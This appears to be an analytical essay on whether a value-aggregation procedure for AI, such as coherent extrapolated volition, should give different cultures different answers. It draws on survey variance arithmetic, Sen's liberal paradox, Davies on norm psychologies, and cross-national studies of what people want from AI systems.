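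Deliberation experiments come closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. Researchers give people balanced information, let them discuss an issue and compare their opinions before and after. To learn about cultures, the experiments would need to compare mixed groups with groups from a single country. If Turks and Swedes moved towards the same view in separate groups, the arguments would probably be responsible. If they did so only in mixed groups, they might be giving way out of politeness. Even a good result would come from only a few days of discussion among people who still had their ordinary biases and loyalties.

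Migrants' children can show the effect of a different upbringing, which lasts much longer than any experiment, but it is easy to mistake their adaptation for reflection. Suppose 30% of people in country A and 70% in country B think a woman may leave her husband, and 60% of the children of migrants from A to B agree. These children may have thought about it and seen the merits of B's view, or they may have adapted to it. To check, we can compare them with the children of migrants from B to A. If only 40% of those children agree, both groups have drifted towards their neighbours' views. Reflection would be a better explanation if both groups moved towards the same view.

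## Should an aggregation procedure give different cultures different answers?

Suppose two countries still disagree after everyone has learned the facts and thought carefully. A procedure that combines their values can give both countries the same answer or give each its own. Whether separate answers are better depends partly on how far apart the countries' values are, whether individuals could choose for themselves, and how much people in one country mind what people in the other do.

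### Separate votes

Suppose two countries vote on a law that people support if they score above some cut-off on respect for tradition. If 10% of the variation in scores is between the countries and the cut-off is midway between their averages, 63% of people in one country and 37% in the other support the law. Separate majority votes then give opposite answers, even though 90% of the variation is within the countries.

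| Between-country share | Support in the higher-scoring country | Support in the other | Laws on which the countries vote differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | 44% | 11% |
| 10% | 63% | 37% | 26% |
| 31% (the average for questions about sexuality) | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The last column covers many laws with different cut-offs, which are assumed to follow a bell curve around the midpoint with the same spread as people's scores within each country. When the between-country share is 10%, the two countries agree on about three quarters of the laws. For example, if the cut-off is one standard deviation above the midpoint, 25% of people in the first country and 9% in the second support the law, so both countries reject it.

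Two countries can vote in opposite ways without having very different values. One could pass a law with 50.1% in favor while the other rejected it with 49.9% in favor, even though their people held almost the same views.

Separate votes matter most to the smaller country. Suppose the first country has 10 million voters, 63% of whom favour the law, and the second has 1 million, 37% of whom favour it. A joint vote passes the law, and 61% of all voters get the result they wanted. Separate votes raise that figure only to 63%, but in the smaller country they raise it from 37% to 63%.

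### One answer per country or one per person

Many decisions are about how much of something to allow or require. Suppose a law sets how many days off work people get when a parent dies, and countries A and B have three people each. Those in A want 2, 4 and 6 days, and those in B want 4, 6 and 8. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the number of days the law gives and the number they want.

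The best single law is the overall average of 5 days, which leaves a total loss of 22. If A has 4 days and B has 6, the total falls to 16. If everyone can choose their own number of days, it falls to zero.

The reduction from 22 to 16 is 27%, which is also the share of variation between the two countries. With squared losses, giving each country its own answer always reduces the loss by the between-country share of variation. If that share is 10%, separate answers remove 10% of the loss, and only individual choice can remove the other 90%.

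The result depends on how we measure loss. If being four days from one's ideal is only twice as bad as being two days from it, separate answers remove about 5% of the loss instead of 10%. If an answer harms only people whose ideal is more than two standard deviations away from it, separate answers reduce the share of people harmed by about a fifth, from 5.8% to 4.6%. Separate answers are therefore more valuable when people can live with a moderate mismatch but suffer badly from a large one.

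The same arithmetic applies to any way of dividing people into groups. Giving each ethnic group within a country its own answer would typically remove only another 1–2% of the loss, going by Desmet and colleagues' figures. Dividing people by religion, age or town might remove more or less of the loss than dividing them by country, depending on the question.

Individual choice is not always possible. People can choose how long to mourn, but a court can't apply a different law of evidence to each witness. A choice can also affect other people, as when a father decides whether his daughter may leave home.

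### When one people minds what another does

Imagine that the Greeks and the Callatiae each gain 4 from following their own funeral rite. Each people also loses *c* if the other follows a different rite from theirs, perhaps because it disgusts them.

If each people follows its own rite, each gets 4 − *c*, for a total of 8 − 2*c*. If both burn their dead, the Greeks get 4. The Callatiae gain nothing from a rite that isn't theirs, and they lose *c* because the Greeks still follow a rite the Callatiae abhor. The total is then 4 − *c*.

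| Loss *c* | Each follows its own rite | Both follow the same rite | Each follows the other's rite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Separate rites are better than a uniform one when *c* is below 4, meaning that each people cares more about its own funerals than about the other's. When *c* is above 4, a uniform rite is better, but a third rite that neither people wanted or objected to would be better still, with a total of zero. In this example, imposing one people's rite on both is never best.

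That changes if the losses are unequal. Suppose smoke from Greek pyres drifts into Callatian towns and the Callatiae lose 10 as a result, while the Greeks don't mind what the Callatiae do. The total is then −2 if each people keeps its own rite, but 4 if the Greeks adopt the Callatian rite. Each people should keep its rite only if it gains more from the rite than the other people loses.

In the last column of the table, where *c* is 5, each people gets −1 if both follow their own rites, but 0 if the Greeks eat their dead and the Callatiae burn theirs. Both would prefer to swap rites. Yet if each people decides about its own funerals, it will choose its own rite, because that gains it 4 whatever the other does.

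The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. No procedure can work for all possible preferences, let at least two people each decide one purely personal matter, and never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. His example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man can choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it, the prude will decline and the neighbour will read it, although both would prefer the prude to read it.

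The problem arises because each person cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Sen later suggested that people might not want all their preferences about other people's lives to count. Similarly, Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition says that a person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want it to include. If the Greeks and the Callatiae would both want their disgust at foreign funerals ignored, *c* falls to zero and separate rites give a total of 8.

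This is reasonable for disgust but not for the smoke, which harms people whatever they think of it. It can be hard to tell which kind of loss is involved. Someone who objects to another country's treatment of women may look like the prude to people in that country, but may be speaking for women who are suffering there.

### Act where people agree, leave the rest open

Yudkowsky's proposal runs once for everyone and acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. He says wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, their wishes are predictable and consistent, and few others strongly disagree.

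Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky thinks a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. For example, if the 10% each cared with a strength of 7 and the 60% with a strength of 1, the minority would win by 70 to 60. Arbital applies this to animals, arguing that few people would gain much from hurting them in a world of superintelligent machines, so a small number of committed vegans should be able to prevent it.

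A small culture could protect a custom in the same way. If 1% of the world's people cared about their funerals with a strength of 100, they would narrowly outweigh everyone else's mild disapproval, with a strength of 1. Dissenters within the culture would count too, so a custom that badly hurt some of them would be harder to defend.

This requires comparing how strongly different people care, which is difficult. Survey respondents in some countries choose the top of the scale for nearly everything, so a procedure that took their answers at face value would give them extra influence.

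Strong preferences can also become threats. Arbital discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for different moral views bargain and use their limited influence on what matters most to them. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that a small minority could exploit this rule. Suppose 1% of participants want to create a hell for everyone else, and that everyone else values heaven at 1 and hell at −100. For them, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that a random dictator should not be the fallback when bargaining fails.

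Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" For example, if our distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

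The AI should leave things alone where people's wishes don't cohere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but people would want different pizza toppings. The AI should stop the paperclip-maker and let people choose their own toppings.

Under these rules, cultures could live differently without the AI deciding which culture anyone belongs to. Suppose the AI needs 60% agreement to forbid something and 90% to require it. If 63% of people in one country and 37% in an equally large one want parents to have a say in marriages, overall support is 50%, so the AI neither requires nor forbids it.

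But if the AI leaves the question of marriage open, someone still has to decide, and that could be the couple, their parents or the government. A pizza topping mainly affects the person eating it, but a rule about marriage may give one person power over another, so leaving such a question open favours whoever already has that power.

Yudkowsky soon became unsure about these rules. He worried that if large changes needed near-unanimity, humanity might never escape the programmers' first design. He therefore came to see the rules as features of a pleasant world, which people could choose later. He thought the initial procedure might need to let a sufficiently strong agreement rewrite everything.

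### Why begin together?

Some of Yudkowsky's readers asked why the AI shouldn't give each person their own wish. He replied that a collective procedure can later hand decisions to individuals, but individuals acting separately could never change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky's hardest case is infants. A six-month-old does not wish to become an adult human being, so an AI that followed only the infant's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into something its parents could not recognise. He thinks most people would object to this, but admits that a future civilisation might not. He wants everyone's extrapolated wishes to settle the matter.

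If programmers began with a separate aggregation procedure for each culture, they would have to decide who belonged to which culture and what each culture could do to the others. They would probably get some of this wrong, especially for people whose parents come from different countries. A single procedure for all cultures could correct such mistakes and could still let each culture choose its own funeral customs.

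A small culture might reasonably distrust this promise, because the majority may never give anything back. One of Yudkowsky's correspondents had the same worry about individual rights and asked why the AI couldn't start with some that no majority could remove. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers would have to choose the rights, and that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He expects people would add a bill of rights themselves. He also concedes that if libertarians are right, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows any coercion.

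### One law for people with different norms

In *The Diversity of Norm Psychologies* (2022), the philosopher Paul Davies argues that it may be impossible to justify one set of laws for a culturally diverse country. He says a set of laws is justified only if it fits everyone's psychology, which requires people to be psychologically similar enough. But people from different cultures acquire different "norm psychologies", the mechanisms by which they learn, follow and enforce social rules. One set of laws therefore probably doesn't fit a diverse population and is probably unjustified.

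Some of his evidence concerns loyalty. Researchers asked people in fifty countries to imagine riding in a car driven by a close friend, who hits a pedestrian while speeding. There are no other witnesses, and the friend's lawyer says that lying about the speed might save the friend from serious consequences. Well over 90% of people in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would refuse to lie, compared with only about a third in South Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

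This difference is much larger than most surveys of values find. If 95% of people give an answer in one country and 33% give it in another of the same size, the difference between the countries accounts for 42% of the variation in answers. But the disagreement may come partly from different beliefs about the courts. People who expect the courts to be harsh or corrupt have more reason to protect a friend from them, even if they value honesty as much as Canadians do.

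Davies largely follows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks the medieval Western Church weakened kinship ties in Europe and so encouraged people to apply the same rules to strangers and relatives. Davies notes that Italy doesn't fit this explanation well. The Church had great influence there, but only 43% of Italians said they would refuse to lie.

An experiment on punishment is more useful for deciding whether laws should differ. Four strangers each receive $20 and decide how much to put into a common fund. The researchers increase the fund by half and divide it equally among the four. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $30. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three end up with $22.50 each and the fourth with $42.50.

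In some versions of the public goods game, players can pay to punish those who don't contribute. Among university students in countries with weak kinship ties, punishment reduced free riding and increased cooperation. In Eastern European and Middle Eastern countries, players who had been punished often took revenge in later rounds on anyone who might have been responsible. This sometimes eliminated the gains from punishment.

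The same rule can have opposite effects in different places. Two countries could agree completely that people should contribute their share and still need different ways of making them do it. A procedure for working out how to achieve people's shared aims would then give the two countries different laws, even though they agreed about values.

Davies also argues that these differences last. Learning norms changes the brain, as learning to read does, and people don't forget how to read when they emigrate. Norms can change, as when colonisers forced the Iban, a people of about half a million, to give up head-hunting over two centuries, but Davies doubts how deep that change went. He expects some differences to persist for decades after people migrate, and sometimes to pass to their children.

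Davies assumes, without argument, that laws are justified only if the people under them are psychologically similar. If he is right, few large countries could justify their laws, and giving each culture its own laws wouldn't solve the problem, because most variation in values is within cultures. Davies accepts something close to this, since he says that laws are also unjustified in a single culture whose members have divided norms.

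Laws can also work without fitting everyone's norms. A witness who thinks loyalty should come first may still tell the truth if lying carries a heavy penalty, or the law may excuse close relatives from testifying. Davies has shown that some laws will be harder to enforce on some people than on others, but it doesn't follow that those people should have a different law.

### Local majorities

A separate answer for each culture reflects only the majority view in that culture. In the first example, 37% of voters in each country lose, and separate votes give them no more freedom than a joint vote would.

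Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the United States in 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had abolished slavery everywhere, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Separate votes would have kept slavery in many states, and enslaved people, who cared most, would have had no vote in any of them. A national vote of white men might also have kept it, so a joint procedure is safer only if it includes the victims and gives their interests enough weight.

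Local decisions can also widen the differences between cultures. Suppose that 10% of the variation lies between two countries, and that each country's laws and schools move its average a tenth of a standard deviation further from the other's in every generation. After three generations, the between-country share would be 29%. Researchers might later cite the larger gap as evidence that the countries had always needed different laws.

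The freedom to leave protects some dissenters. If anyone could move to a country whose laws suited them, local differences would let more people live as they wished. But the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Fauziya Kassindja needed her family's help to leave Togo, and most girls her age could not have gone to another country alone.

### What people want from AI systems

Companies that make AI systems already face a version of this problem, because people in many countries use the same system and want different things from it. To make a language model more helpful, developers commonly show people several answers to a request, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. If developers combine everyone's choices, the model may learn a single compromise. They could instead tailor its answers to each country or person.

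*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to compare the two kinds of variation. The researchers surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose from four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced and one was a language model's default.

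The researchers mainly used two contrasts that explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. People's preferences varied widely along both contrasts in every country, but the contrasts did not explain the differences in preferences between countries.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the requests were everyday and non-political. The World Values Survey includes questions about God and abortion, whereas the requests in their study were for productivity tips and travel advice. Their finding is good evidence that Indians and Italians want similar kinds of help with a wedding toast, but weak evidence about what they would want an AI to say about divorce.

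The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Still, differences between the countries account for only about 3% of the variation in whether people chose the default. A single choice is a noisy measure of what someone wants, so these differences may account for more of the variation in people's lasting preferences.

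Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, which differed from people more than the countries differed from each other. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

This can also hide what people want, because they can only choose from the answers they see. If a grieving person wants an answer that refers to their faith, but all four answers are secular, the researchers won't learn of that preference. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the chance that at least one was traditional rose from 15% to 60%.

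Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and no other value was requested by as many as a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted views that most people reject. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safeguards should be.

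Cultural region was one of the most consistent predictors of what people asked for, along with gender and education, but two people from the same region may easily want different things. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, which may have made the regions look more alike than they are.

Other recent studies find a similar pattern in attitudes to AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that about 5% of the variation in support for military AI across nine countries lies between countries. Individual attitudes, such as optimism about AI and willingness to use military force, accounted for nearly half of that. Countries differ partly because these attitudes are more common in some than in others, and a person's willingness to use military force predicts their support for military AI better than their country does.

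*CompanionSim* (2026) examined how people in four countries rate an AI that behaves like a companion. People found the AI slightly less likable and trustworthy when it behaved this way. Average ratings differed substantially between countries, but the effect of the behaviour did not differ significantly. A developer could therefore make the same change to this behaviour in all four countries and expect a similar response.

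Some weak evidence supports the other side. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people in countries culturally further from the United States, as measured by cultural FST, tended to see a chatbot as more human. The correlation was 0.52, but one that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

Tailoring by country may also give people what others expect them to want. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people about situations set in various countries, including their own, and separated the local norm from what they would choose themselves. The gap between them varied by country. People also agreed with each other least about situations in their own country, perhaps because they know how varied it is and have only a simple picture of the others. An AI that learned Brazilian norms from foreigners might confidently give Brazilians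 advice that many of them would reject.

If 5% of the variation in what people want lies between countries, tailoring answers by country would remove 5% of the squared loss. Asking each user a single question would remove 25%, provided the answer correlated at 0.5 with what they wanted. Developers should still use a person's location for some purposes, since someone asking about inheritance needs to know the local law. But for matters of value, asking people what they want would usually be better than guessing from their nationality.

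Developers also have to choose how the AI behaves before anyone has told it anything. Many participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A shared default that each person can change would suit them better than a fixed version for each country.

Personal tailoring, like other individual choices, is limited by its effects on other people. If a father asks an AI how to stop his grown daughter from living alone, an answer that fits his values may help him control her. The daughter also has preferences about that answer, and the AI can't satisfy both of them by giving each a personal version.
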